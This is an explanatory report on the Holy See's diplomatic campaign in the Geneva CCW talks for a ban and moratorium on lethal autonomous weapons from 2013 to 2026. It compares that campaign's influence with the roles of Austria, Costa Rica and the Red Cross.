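# The Holy See's diplomacy on autonomous weapons in Geneva: influence and limits

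## What standing does the Holy See have in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons?

The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church. It has legal personality in international law, so it joins treaties, exchanges ambassadors and sits at intergovernmental conferences in its own name. Vatican City State, the territory in Rome that it governs, is a separate legal entity. Since 2013 the Holy See's diplomats in Geneva have pressed other governments to outlaw weapons that select and attack targets without human control. They have done most of this work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 those parties agreed to work on an international instrument over the next two years, without committing themselves to a treaty.

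The Holy See is a full party to the CCW, with the same formal rights as France or India. Press reports on the talks usually call its representative the "permanent observer", an accurate title that refers to the Holy See's status at the United Nations.

### The weapons and the treaty

States have not agreed on a final legal definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the term used in the talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, gives a plain working definition in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026): weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". After a person switches the weapon on, sensors and software determine what it hits, when and where, and the user will probably not know any of this in advance. According to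 the ICRC, such weapons are already in use and spreading fast.

In 2021, the Holy See responded to reports of swarms of "kamikaze" mini-drones, as the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* recounts. These drones carry an explosive charge and destroy themselves on impact. A swarm is autonomous in the sense of the Geneva talks if a soldier only launches it towards a district, and software on board compares camera images with a stored profile of a military vehicle and steers the drones into whatever matches. It is not autonomous if a soldier watches the video feed and steers each drone to its target. The airframe and the explosive may be identical in both cases, which makes these weapons harder to regulate than a mine or a laser, since a rule has to address software and the way people use it.

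States adopted the CCW in Geneva on 10 October 1980 without software in mind, and it entered into force on 2 December 1983. Its main text is a framework that covers matters such as scope, membership and amendment, while separate protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. The first three cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, and incendiary weapons. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and can add others later, according to the treaty text in *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1981), available online from RESDAL, a Latin American defence research network. Two parties to the convention can therefore have quite different obligations.

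Article 8 of the Convention provides for new protocols. Any party may propose one on a type of weapon that the existing protocols do not cover, and a conference of the parties may adopt it. The protocol then binds only the states that accept it, and it takes effect six months after the twentieth acceptance. The parties have done this twice:

- Protocol IV bans blinding laser weapons. A Review Conference, the CCW's highest decision-making meeting, adopted it in Vienna on 13 October 1995, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998. It has 111 parties, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*.
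- Protocol V deals with explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells. An ordinary meeting of the parties adopted it in Geneva on 28 November 2003. It entered into force on 12 November 2006 and has 99 parties, as the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocole relatif aux restes explosifs de guerre* shows.

The laser protocol is the closer precedent for autonomous weapons. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, published an assessment that the protocol was only the second ban on a weapon before it was used on the battlefield, after the 1868 ban on exploding bullets. The Holy See was one of the twenty states whose acceptance brought the protocol into force. If the ICRC is right about the current use of autonomous weapons, it is probably too late to ban them that early.

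### The talks in outline

The CCW discussions began in 2014, when the parties started holding expert meetings (Le Poidevin, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Reuters, 2026). In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) as a standing forum (United Nations, *Final report*, 2017). The GGE is open to every party and has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017.

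For its first years the group had no draft to work on. In 2023 the parties instructed it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), which left open what kind of instrument it would be. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then produced a "rolling text", which he revised from session to session. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists full versions dated 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025, along with revisions of single passages, and the chair circulated another draft in December 2025. The text concerns systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention, and it proposes "context appropriate human judgment and control" as the safeguard.

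Support for the draft grew quickly in the last year of the mandate. When the March 2026 session opened, over 40 states favoured moving to negotiations based on the rolling text, and by the end of the week over 70 did, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Russia and the United States were among the states that opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough. The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026).

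The Seventh Review Conference followed and ran into the early hours of 21 November. Its president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, said afterwards that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate", as AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports. The Holy See had wanted more than this, having called for a binding instrument and, until one exists, a moratorium on developing and using these weapons. It repeated the call for a moratorium as late as February 2026 in the Conference on Disarmament, a different Geneva body, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

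### An observer at the United Nations

The Holy See has been a Permanent Observer State at the United Nations since 6 April 1964. Its rights there rested largely on custom and invitation until 1 July 2004, when the General Assembly set them out in resolution 58/314. The Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations* reproduces the text.

The resolution allows the Holy See to take part in the Assembly's general debate, speak on any agenda item in plenary, reply to other speakers, and have its communications issued as official documents without asking a member state to submit them. The Holy See may also co-sponsor draft resolutions, but only those that "make reference to the Holy See". It may not vote or put forward candidates.

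Six weeks later, the Secretary-General explained in a note how the United Nations would apply each of these rights, and some of them look narrower as a result (United Nations, 2004). The Holy See can never be the sole sponsor of a draft, even one about itself, and the Assembly acts on such a draft only if a member state asks it to. The Holy See may raise a point of order only in proceedings that involve it, and it may not appeal against the chair's ruling or move to adjourn or close a debate. The right to co-sponsor is nearly useless for autonomous weapons, because a resolution on the subject would be unlikely to mention the Holy See.

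The same note contains an exception for some conferences under the Assembly's auspices that are open to "all States", meaning the members of the United Nations and of its specialised agencies. The Holy See belongs to at least one such agency, so at these conferences it sits in alphabetical order, proposes texts, stands for office and votes. The restrictions thus come from the General Assembly's membership rules, not from any general doubt about the Holy See's capacity to act as a state. In den Bosch told Reuters that, without agreement in the CCW, some countries might pursue a separate treaty elsewhere. If they did so at an "all States" conference convened by the Assembly, the Holy See could vote on the text.

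### A party to the CCW

The Holy See acceded to the CCW on 22 July 1997 and accepted Protocols I, II and III, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. It accepted the laser protocol on the same day. It also accepted the stricter 1996 version of the protocol on mines that day, as the Dutch government's treaty database shows in Verdragenbank's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*. Protocol V followed on 13 December 2005. (A Holy See declaration of 2005, which the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (2006) prints in English, dates the original accession to 16 June 1997. This is probably the date on the document itself, and 22 July the date on which the United Nations received it.)

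On 9 December 2002 the Holy See accepted an amendment that extends the Convention to civil wars. The amended article preserves a government's right to restore law and order "by all legitimate means", and the Holy See stated that it reads those words in conformity with international humanitarian law and the United Nations Charter (Verdragenbank, *Amendment to Article I of the Convention*). Only 88 of the 128 parties have accepted the amendment, according to the UN disarmament office's list (UNODA, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, 2025). With this amendment, the Holy See has taken on every obligation that the CCW offers, which many larger states have not done.

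The Holy See's declarations on joining indicate that it was willing to accept compromises but wanted stronger rules. In 1997 it called the changes to the protocol on mines "insufficient and inadequate" and presented its accession as support for a total ban on anti-personnel mines. In 2005 it welcomed Protocol V as proof that the Convention could still grow, but regretted that the text was not firmer.

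The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) show the rights of a party most clearly, because they distinguish parties from several classes of observer. The table compares those rights with the Holy See's position in the General Assembly.

| Act | General Assembly, as observer | CCW, as party |
|---|---|---|
| Speak | Yes, after the last member state on the list | Yes, in the order in which delegations ask |
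| Reply to another speaker | Yes | Yes |
| Circulate documents | Yes, directly | Yes, including working papers |
| Propose text | Only as co-sponsor of a draft that mentions the Holy See | Yes, both proposals and amendments |
| Move to adjourn or close debate | No | Yes |
| Appeal against the chair's ruling | No | Yes |
| Hold office | No right to put forward candidates | Eligible for president, vice-president or committee chair |
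| Take part in the decision | No vote | Joins or withholds consensus |

The Holy See has used several of these rights. For the Sixth Review Conference in 2021, it submitted a working paper on how to translate ethical concerns into rules for autonomous weapons, which it cited by its CCW document number in a later statement. The speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2016) puts the Holy See between Greece and Slovenia, ahead of dozens of states. In New York, it would have spoken after all the member states.

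The Holy See does not always use the rights that come with its status. The United Nations' *Working paper* (2025) on autonomous weapons, which five countries submitted to the parties' meeting in November 2025, names 44 sponsors. They include Palestine, which, like the Holy See, is an observer at the United Nations and a party to the CCW. The Holy See is not among them. Its status was no obstacle, so its absence must have been a choice or an oversight.

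The two positions differ most in the last row of the table. The CCW adopts a decision only if no party objects, so the Holy See could legally block one by itself. In November 2024, Russia alone forced the annual meeting to proceed informally by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure without limits on observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). When the General Assembly in New York votes on a resolution on autonomous weapons, the Holy See's delegate can make a speech and circulate it but cannot vote.

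The power to block consensus is of limited use to a delegation that wants new rules. Blocking leaves existing law unchanged, which suits governments that are content with it. In November 2026, the Holy See could have objected to the word "elaborate" as too weak, but the likely result would have been no mandate at all. The decision passed because no party, including the Holy See, blocked it.

### The mission in Geneva

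The Holy See conducts this diplomacy through its permanent mission to the United Nations in Geneva, which is usually headed by an archbishop. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero held the post when he addressed the GGE in 2024, according to WFIN's *Holy See urges 'moratorium' on development of autonomous killing weapons*. Two of his predecessors, Silvano Tomasi and Ivan Jurkovič, also spoke on autonomous weapons at CCW meetings.

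The confusion over the Holy See's status starts with the title of its head of mission, who is called "Permanent Observer" because of the post at the United Nations but represents a full party at CCW meetings. Independent Catholic News' *Holy See tells UN* uses the observer's title for Tomasi in a report on a speech to the CCW parties, and Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) does the same for Jurkovič. The title is correct in both reports, but a reader of either could easily conclude that the Holy See has no part in the decision.

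The Holy See has no arms industry and no army apart from the small Swiss Guard that protects the pope. The Monitor, a group that tracks anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, reports in its profile *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* that the Holy See has never used, produced or stockpiled either weapon. This weakens its bargaining position, because it has no weapons programme to give up in exchange for another state's restraint, and its signature on a treaty would not remove any autonomous weapons from service. But it also has no generals or arms exporters to satisfy, and other delegations cannot easily accuse it of seeking a military advantage, though they can reply that restraint is easy for a government with nothing to lose by it.

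The treaty on cluster munitions suggests that the Holy See can play a central role in arms negotiations even though it has no weapons. It belonged to the core group of states that steered the Oslo Process, the negotiations outside the CCW that produced the ban, and it signed and ratified the treaty on the same day, 3 December 2008. In 2011 and 2012 it coordinated work on the treaty's general status and operation with Zambia. However, the states in the Oslo Process had set out to ban the weapon, whereas in the CCW the Holy See has to persuade governments that have the technology and do not want to rule out using it.

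## What has the Holy See asked for, and what effect can be shown?

Since 2013, the Holy See's diplomats have consistently argued that killing requires a moral judgment that no machine can make. They first asked for a discussion, then for a ban, later for a moratorium as well, and most recently for a ban on some autonomous weapons and rules for the rest. Campaigners quote these appeals and two popes have brought them wide publicity, but there is no evidence that the appeals changed a negotiated text or a government's position.

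### How the demands changed

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi raised autonomous weapons at the annual meeting of CCW parties on 14 November 2013. His speech, which the US bishops' conference later published as *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (Tomasi, 2017), deals mostly with remotely piloted drones. On autonomous weapons, he supported a mandate "to start thinking about these important and urgent matters" but did not ask for a ban. At the first expert meeting, on 13 May 2014, he went further, saying that "meaningful human intervention" must always be present in decisions over life and death. He cited the protocol on blinding lasers as a model for acting before a weapon spreads, but still did not propose a ban (full text in Vatican Radio, *Archb. Tomasi*, 2014).

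In April 2015, the Holy See's mission proposed a ban on lethal weapons that can escape effective human control. It made the proposal in a paper on ethics, which appears in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, a collection from a Catholic foundation near Geneva, edited by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi. The mission added: "It is not the autonomy that is covered by the prohibition". This rule would ban a simple automatic gun that its user could not stop, but not a far more sophisticated weapon under firm supervision.

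A year later the mission asked the CCW to prohibit all LAWS that operate without human supervision. The 2016 paper also sets three conditions for human control. A person must be able to switch off the autonomous mode at any time, the user must know the area and everything likely to be in it, and the user must know all the ways the machine could behave. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles over empty sea might come close to meeting these conditions, but a drone that searches a city for fighters would not. A machine that rewrites its own program would also fail, because nobody can list its behaviour in advance. Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič was still asking for a general ban in November 2018, when he called on the parties to make a "courageous and enlightened decision", as Catholic News Agency reported.

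The demand for a moratorium does not appear in Tomasi's two speeches or in the papers of 2015 and 2016, but it was established by the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Monsignor John Putzer, then in charge of the mission, repeated it there and called for treaty negotiations (Zengarini, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*). He also asked for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent" human supervision. He defined supervision as adequate if it upholds ethical principles and the law of war, meaningful if a person guides the weapon's research, development and use even where no specific rule exists, and consistent if the weapon can never contradict the purpose that a human authority has set. The Holy See's working paper on ethics for that conference is CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3.

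By 2024 the Holy See was moving towards the two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. In March Archbishop Ettore Balestrero urged the GGE to prioritise both prohibition and regulation, according to Merlo (2024), *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*. In August he supported the chair's plan to identify systems that are "wholly or partially incompatible" with international law and to set prohibitions and restrictions accordingly (Balestrero (2024), *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*). But in New York in May 2025 the Holy See (2025) backed a treaty "prohibiting" LAWS by 2026 and did not mention regulating anything else.

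The Holy See made its most specific request in working paper CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10 of November 2026. It asked for a moratorium on all LAWS, with a "clear and specific prohibition" on those that target human beings or can be expected to cause accidental casualties, as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Under its proposal, a binding treaty would regulate the remaining systems, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). The Red Cross had already proposed a similar distinction between weapons that target people and weapons that target objects.

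| Date | Occasion | Prohibition sought | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | CCW annual meeting | None | No |
| May 2014 | First expert meeting | None | No |
| April 2015 | Ethics paper | Lethal weapons that can escape human control | No |
| April 2016 | Working paper | All LAWS | No |
| November 2018 | CCW annual meeting | All LAWS | Not reported |
| December 2021 | Sixth Review Conference | Treaty negotiations | Yes |
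| August 2024 | GGE | Some systems, with restrictions on others | Yes |
| May 2025 | Statement in New York | All LAWS | No |
| November 2026 | Seventh Review Conference | Systems that target people or risk accidental casualties | Yes |

InfoVaticana describes the Holy See's position as more than a decade old, which is true of both the reasoning and the demand for a ban, first made in April 2015. But the ban it seeks has become narrower. The 2016 version seems to cover an unsupervised system that fires only at missiles, whereas under the 2026 paper such a system would probably be regulated instead.

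### Why a machine may not decide to kill

The Holy See's argument has four steps:

1. Killing in war requires moral judgment. The law tells soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, but someone has to work out what those rules mean in a particular street on a particular day. The 2015 paper uses Aristotle's and Thomas Aquinas's term for this ability, "prudence". People learn it by experience, and it sometimes tells them to break the letter of a rule to save its spirit.
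2. A machine can choose but cannot decide. Pope Francis drew this distinction before the G7 leaders in June 2024, and Balestrero took it to the GGE two months later. A choice is a technical selection among options. An ethical decision also weighs the values at stake and the duties that follow from them.
3. A machine cannot answer for what it does. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, its user can blame a software bug, a design fault or lost communications. The mission warned in 2016 that commanders who know they have this excuse may take less care.
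4. Nobody may therefore hand the decision to a machine.

Jurkovič also told the GGE in 2017 that for a machine a human person is "only a datum". The 2026 working paper includes a similar complaint that artificial intelligence reduces victims to data (Payne (2026), *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*).

Suppose a drone detects an armed enemy fighter whom the law allows it to attack. A soldier in the same place might see a frightened boy and hold fire. The legal scholar Diego Mauri discusses this kind of case in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Once the conditions in its program are met, the machine will call off the attack only if something it measures changes, while a person can refuse out of compassion alone. The example has only moral force because, as Mauri concedes, the law does not require anyone to spare a legitimate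 target.

The Holy See used the Martens Clause, a passage in the law of war dating from 1899, to give the argument legal force. Where no treaty rule applies, the clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The Holy See alluded to it in April 2018 and named it that August, pointing out that the CCW's preamble contains it. According to Mauri, the diplomats of 1899 deliberately left the wording vague as a compromise. The Holy See can therefore apply the clause to a new weapon, but governments can also deny that it bans anything in particular.

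The last step of the argument is the most open to challenge. Somebody always decides to launch an autonomous weapon, and a government can say that this is the human decision the Holy See wants. On Mauri's reading, the Holy See requires human control in each attack. The three conditions of 2016 soften this requirement, since a person who knows the area, knows everything the weapon might do and can stop it at any time does in a sense control each attack. The dispute is then over how much the user must know at launch and for how long they must be able to intervene.

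### Would machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Soldiers who are exhausted, terrified or bent on revenge sometimes kill people they should not. A machine feels none of this and has no life of its own to protect. Several lawyers whom Mauri cites, including Michael Schmitt and Marco Sassòli, have defended autonomous weapons or stressed their possible legal advantages, and supporters expect machines to eventually understand a battlefield better than people do. If they are right, more people would die under a ban. For example, if soldiers wrongly killed ten civilians on average in a certain kind of urban raid and machines would kill four, a state that followed the Holy See's advice would accept six more deaths per raid so that a person made the decision.

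The mission raised this objection in 2015. It replied that an officer with serious training in the law and a feeling for human values can reduce the barbarity of war, and called this "demonstrable". It gave no figures, and it compared the machine with a good officer, while the objection is about ordinary soldiers under stress. In a different reply, the 2016 paper argues that no program can apply proportionality properly because it involves things nobody can quantify. Mauri calls such arguments the "technological objection" and points out that they last only until the technology improves.

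Tomasi gave a better answer in 2014, when he argued that programming a weapon to comply with the law of war would be insufficient "even if possible", because no human being would be meaningfully involved in the killing. Neither better software nor any number of lives saved could refute this argument, but it will convince only people who think that it matters in itself who makes the decision. The Holy See has sometimes blurred the point by mixing it with a factual claim. In its *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies*, it argued that autonomous weapons cannot obey the law of war because they are not "morally responsible subjects". But a commander can lawfully use a weapon that is not a responsible subject, such as a rifle.

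The Holy See also makes practical arguments that would hold even if the machines obeyed the law perfectly. Tomasi warned that a government whose own soldiers are safe takes less political risk in going to war. That could make wars more frequent. He also warned that other countries would soon copy the technology. The 2016 paper adds the risks of hacking and an arms race, and the 2026 paper warns that opposing algorithms could interact in unforeseen ways and set off "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation". These are probably the stronger arguments for a government unmoved by the argument from conscience.

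### Early speeches and borrowed words

Tomasi spoke in 2013, at the start of the CCW's work on autonomous weapons, so the Holy See was one of the early states to address the subject. Human Rights Watch had already published a report against "killer robots" in 2012, and Christof Heyns, the UN expert on unlawful killings, had reported to the Human Rights Council in April 2013. In her introduction to the Holy See's papers, Alice de La Rochefoucauld writes that the mission worked "from the beginning" with partner states, the Red Cross and campaigners for a mandate to negotiate a ban. Her account is friendly to the mission, and Tomasi's 2013 speech supports only a mandate for discussion.

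By October 2019 the Holy See was one of 30 states calling for a prohibition on autonomous weapons. But according to Mauri, it was one of the few to ask whether removing people from the decision to kill is permissible at all, however accurate the weapon.

The Holy See's words are harder to find in the GGE's texts. In August 2024 Balestrero welcomed two phrases in the chair's rolling text, "appropriate control" and "human judgement", and asked for clearer definitions of them. The chair later combined the two ideas in the safeguard he proposed, "context appropriate human judgment and control". But both phrases were in the draft before Balestrero praised them, so his approval does not show that the Holy See put them there.

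In the same speech he called it "of fundamental importance" to retain references to human dignity and ethics. It is unclear whether the later drafts kept them, though comparing each version with the session records could settle this. Even if the references survived, the Holy See would not necessarily deserve the credit. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) says that Human Rights Watch and Heyns had made the dignity argument and that some CCW parties had since adopted it. No evidence connects a specific phrase in a GGE text to a Holy See proposal.

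The 2026 working paper's timing also made influence unlikely. It is dated 19 November, the day before the conference was due to end, so other delegations had little time to use it unless they had seen it earlier.

### Two proposals without takers

The moratorium is the easiest demand to check. The Holy See repeated it after 2021. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, its foreign minister, asked the General Assembly in September 2023 for a pause long enough to negotiate an agreement (The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023)). Balestrero asked the GGE for an "immediate" moratorium in 2024, and the Holy See asked again in February and November 2026. The CCW parties have not adopted one, and their November 2026 decision does not halt development or use while they work on an instrument.

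The Holy See's other proposal is an international organisation for artificial intelligence. In 2021 Putzer described a body that would help all states exchange scientific and technological information for peaceful uses. Gallagher brought the idea to the General Assembly in 2023. According to InfoVaticana, the 2026 working paper proposed that the organisation supervise the development of autonomous weapons. That would be a much more intrusive role than helping states exchange information. There is no sign that the GGE took up the proposal.

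### Who cites the Holy See

Campaigners find the Holy See useful. The day after the pope presented his encyclical on artificial intelligence in May 2026, Human Rights Watch told undecided states, in *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), to take the Vatican's view into account, along with those of other countries and civil society groups. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, distributes the Holy See's early statements through *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*. Catholic Review reports that Jonathan Frerichs, who represented the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi in Geneva, said the Holy See had put the case "as well as anybody".

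All of these people already wanted new rules, and Frerichs works for a Catholic organisation. Their citations show that the Holy See gives its allies useful material. A hesitant government citing the Holy See to explain its position would be stronger evidence of influence, but no such case has come to light. The Holy See also often borrows from others. It took the 2026 deadline for a treaty from the UN Secretary-General, whose call it endorsed in a statement to the United Nations (Holy See), and Balestrero cited a 2024 conference in Vienna as proof of growing public concern.

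### What the popes added

A pope can attract more attention than an archbishop in a Geneva conference room. Francis told the G7 leaders in 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being" and urged them to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons. His successor, Leo XIV, made artificial intelligence the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, and presented it in person on 25 May 2026. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo warns of "a violent culture of power" in which war comes to seem necessary or inevitable. The US bishops' conference (USCCB) opens its *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026) more bluntly, with the sentence "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable."

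AFP's report, in Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026), led with the pope's call to "disarm" artificial intelligence. It also covered his rejection of "just war" theory as outdated and his quarrel with the White House over the war in Iran. The encyclical therefore reached a far larger audience than any working paper, but as part of a wider political argument, and an American official could easily read it as criticism of the administration. It also started a debate among Catholics in the security field. In *Balancing Morality and Lethality in Military AI* (2026), Albert and Wiley, two of those Catholics, look for a way to respect the pope's teaching while keeping an American advantage in military AI, a goal well short of a ban.

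On 30 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Review Conference opened, Leo urged the states that would meet in Geneva to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. He was speaking at a Vatican meeting on the future of AI that the Pontifical Academy for Life had organised with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI (Constantin (2026), *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI*). He said that the world already knows many of the ethical principles and now needs institutions to apply them, with "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability".

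The meeting is good evidence that the Vatican can bring AI specialists together and put the Geneva talks on their agenda. The encyclical also gave the Holy See's diplomats a text to cite, and they cited it in their November working paper. But the conference adopted neither the ban nor the moratorium, and there is no evidence that any delegation changed its instructions because of the pope.

### Did any government change its mind?

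Support for new rules has grown a great deal, although the available counts measure different things. Mauri's list for October 2019 has 30 states in favour of a prohibition, while by May 2026 Human Rights Watch counted 130 in favour of a binding instrument, including states that want only regulation. The Holy See was asking for a treaty throughout this period, but so were dozens of governments, the Red Cross and a worldwide campaign, and their separate effects cannot be determined from these counts.

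If papal authority moved governments, one might expect Catholic countries to respond first, but the 2019 list fits that pattern only partly. Fifteen of its 30 states are in Latin America, but it also includes China, Algeria, Pakistan and Zimbabwe and omits Italy, Spain, Poland and the Philippines. In 2025, Italy and Spain did join the group that declared itself ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*), though this committed them only to talks and not to a ban.

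Under the consensus rule, the consent of the United States and Russia matters most, but the United States moved in the opposite direction from the Holy See's requests. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy" into their planning and tactics (Crux 2026).

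## How does its role compare with those of Austria, Costa Rica and the Red Cross?

Austria, Costa Rica and the ICRC also want a treaty on autonomous weapons, and their influence on the talks is easier to trace than the Holy See's. Austria won large majorities for its resolutions in the UN General Assembly, Costa Rica rallied its region behind a common demand, and the ICRC proposed rules that closely match parts of the GGE's draft. The Holy See asked for a ban six years before the ICRC called for new binding rules, but it mostly acted alone. It did not make a detailed proposal until November 2026, and half of the central clause resembled one the ICRC had published in 2021.

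### Austria

Austria wants a binding CCW protocol that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Austria and the Holy See are both parties to the CCW, but Austria is also a member of the United Nations and can sponsor resolutions and vote in New York. In August 2018 it joined Brazil and Chile in proposing that the CCW's parties negotiate a binding instrument. The parties did not agree, and the GGE continued its discussions.

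Austria then took the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It adopted the second in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3 and the third in December 2025 by 164 to 6, according to Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit humanitarian worker writing on an ICRC blog. Fifteen states abstained on the second and seven on the third. The third resolution lost an important supporter, the United States, which had voted for the first two but voted against this one.

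These resolutions do not oblige anyone to give up a weapon, but they kept the discussion going. The first led to the UN Secretary-General's report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and the second to informal consultations in New York in May 2025, which were open to states outside the CCW. The Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* records that the Dutch ambassador who briefed that meeting defended the Geneva talks by saying that the CCW's parties "include all major military powers". The Holy See, which cannot vote in the Assembly, probably made its New York statement of May 2025 at these consultations, a forum that Austria had helped to create.

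Austria hosted a conference in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, which drew participants from 144 countries. In the Holy See's statement to the GGE that August, Balestrero welcomed the "prominent role" the conference had given to ethics and spoke of a growing "conscience publique". The phrase echoes the Martens Clause, so Austria had given the Holy See evidence for its legal argument.

In October 2026 Austria again sought a negotiating mandate, this time with Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Their proposal contained no prohibitions. It would have given an expert group 25 days in 2027 to negotiate a protocol based on the GGE's work and required a draft by that year's annual meeting, according to Løvold (2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Review Conference did not agree to negotiate a binding instrument, an outcome that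 the Lausanne law professor Andreas Ziegler called a "minimal consensus" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

Austria's diplomats also did much of the daily work of the talks. Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil each spoke at least ten times at the GGE's March 2026 session, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project. Neither the Holy See nor Costa Rica is on its list of countries that spoke at least five times.

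### Costa Rica

Costa Rica is the most useful comparison for the Holy See because it abolished its army in 1948 and has no weapons programme to bargain with either. It has the same formal rights in the CCW as the Holy See, plus a vote in the UN General Assembly in New York. It wants a binding instrument that combines prohibitions with regulations.

Costa Rica has pursued a new protocol mainly by writing texts with other states. In 2022 it joined Argentina and eight other states in sponsoring the *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The same year, according to UNODA's meeting documents, it and seven partners submitted a draft titled "Protocol VI", numbered to follow the protocol on explosive remnants of war. Other delegations can accept, amend or reject the clauses of such a draft, which is harder to do with an appeal to conscience. The GGE did not adopt it, but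 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, included it in a survey of the main proposals, *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

On 23 and 24 February 2023, Costa Rica hosted a conference of Latin American and Caribbean states in Belén, near San José. More than 30 states backed the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. The Caribbean Community issued its own declaration later that year, and the West African bloc ECOWAS followed with a communiqué from Freetown in 2024. Owuamanam cites all three as regional calls for a treaty. The order of events suggests that Belén served as a model, though the other two regions might well have acted without it.

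Coalitions of this kind take work to maintain. Two of the eight sponsors of "Protocol VI", Argentina and the Philippines, did not sign either of the large group texts of 2025 discussed below. Costa Rica signed both, but it did not co-sponsor Austria's October 2026 proposal, and its most visible work dates from 2022 and 2023.

### The Red Cross

The ICRC is not a state, so it cannot be a party to the CCW, join a consensus or block one. It attends as an observer, speaks and submits papers. Its influence rests on its special role under the Geneva Conventions, its legal expertise and its work in war zones.

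In May 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and banning autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. It wanted to regulate the rest by limiting their targets, where and for how long they operate, and the situations in which armed forces use them, and by requiring human supervision. It explained its legal reasoning more fully in a position paper in late 2025, which the ICRC dates to December and Owuamanam to October.

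Some of the ICRC's proposals closely match the GGE's draft. In 2024 the group provisionally agreed on a working description of LAWS. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for a treaty, noted in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) that this broadly matched the scope the ICRC had proposed. By the summer of 2026 the GGE's draft report also prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. This is close to the ICRC's first ban, but it also follows from the older rule against indiscriminate attacks, so it cannot be credited to the ICRC alone. In a further sign of the ICRC's influence, more than 40 states wrote in a joint paper in November 2025 that the draft had "benefitted from the engagement and expert insights" of the ICRC and non-governmental organisations (United Nations).

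The ICRC also lost two important points, as its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows. The draft did not ban weapons that target people, and it dropped a rule from the December 2025 version that would have limited the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. The ICRC illustrates the purpose of this rule with a civilian bus, which, unlike a tank, can become a lawful target and then stop being one. The bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but a weapon programmed to attack it might strike after it has returned to ordinary service.

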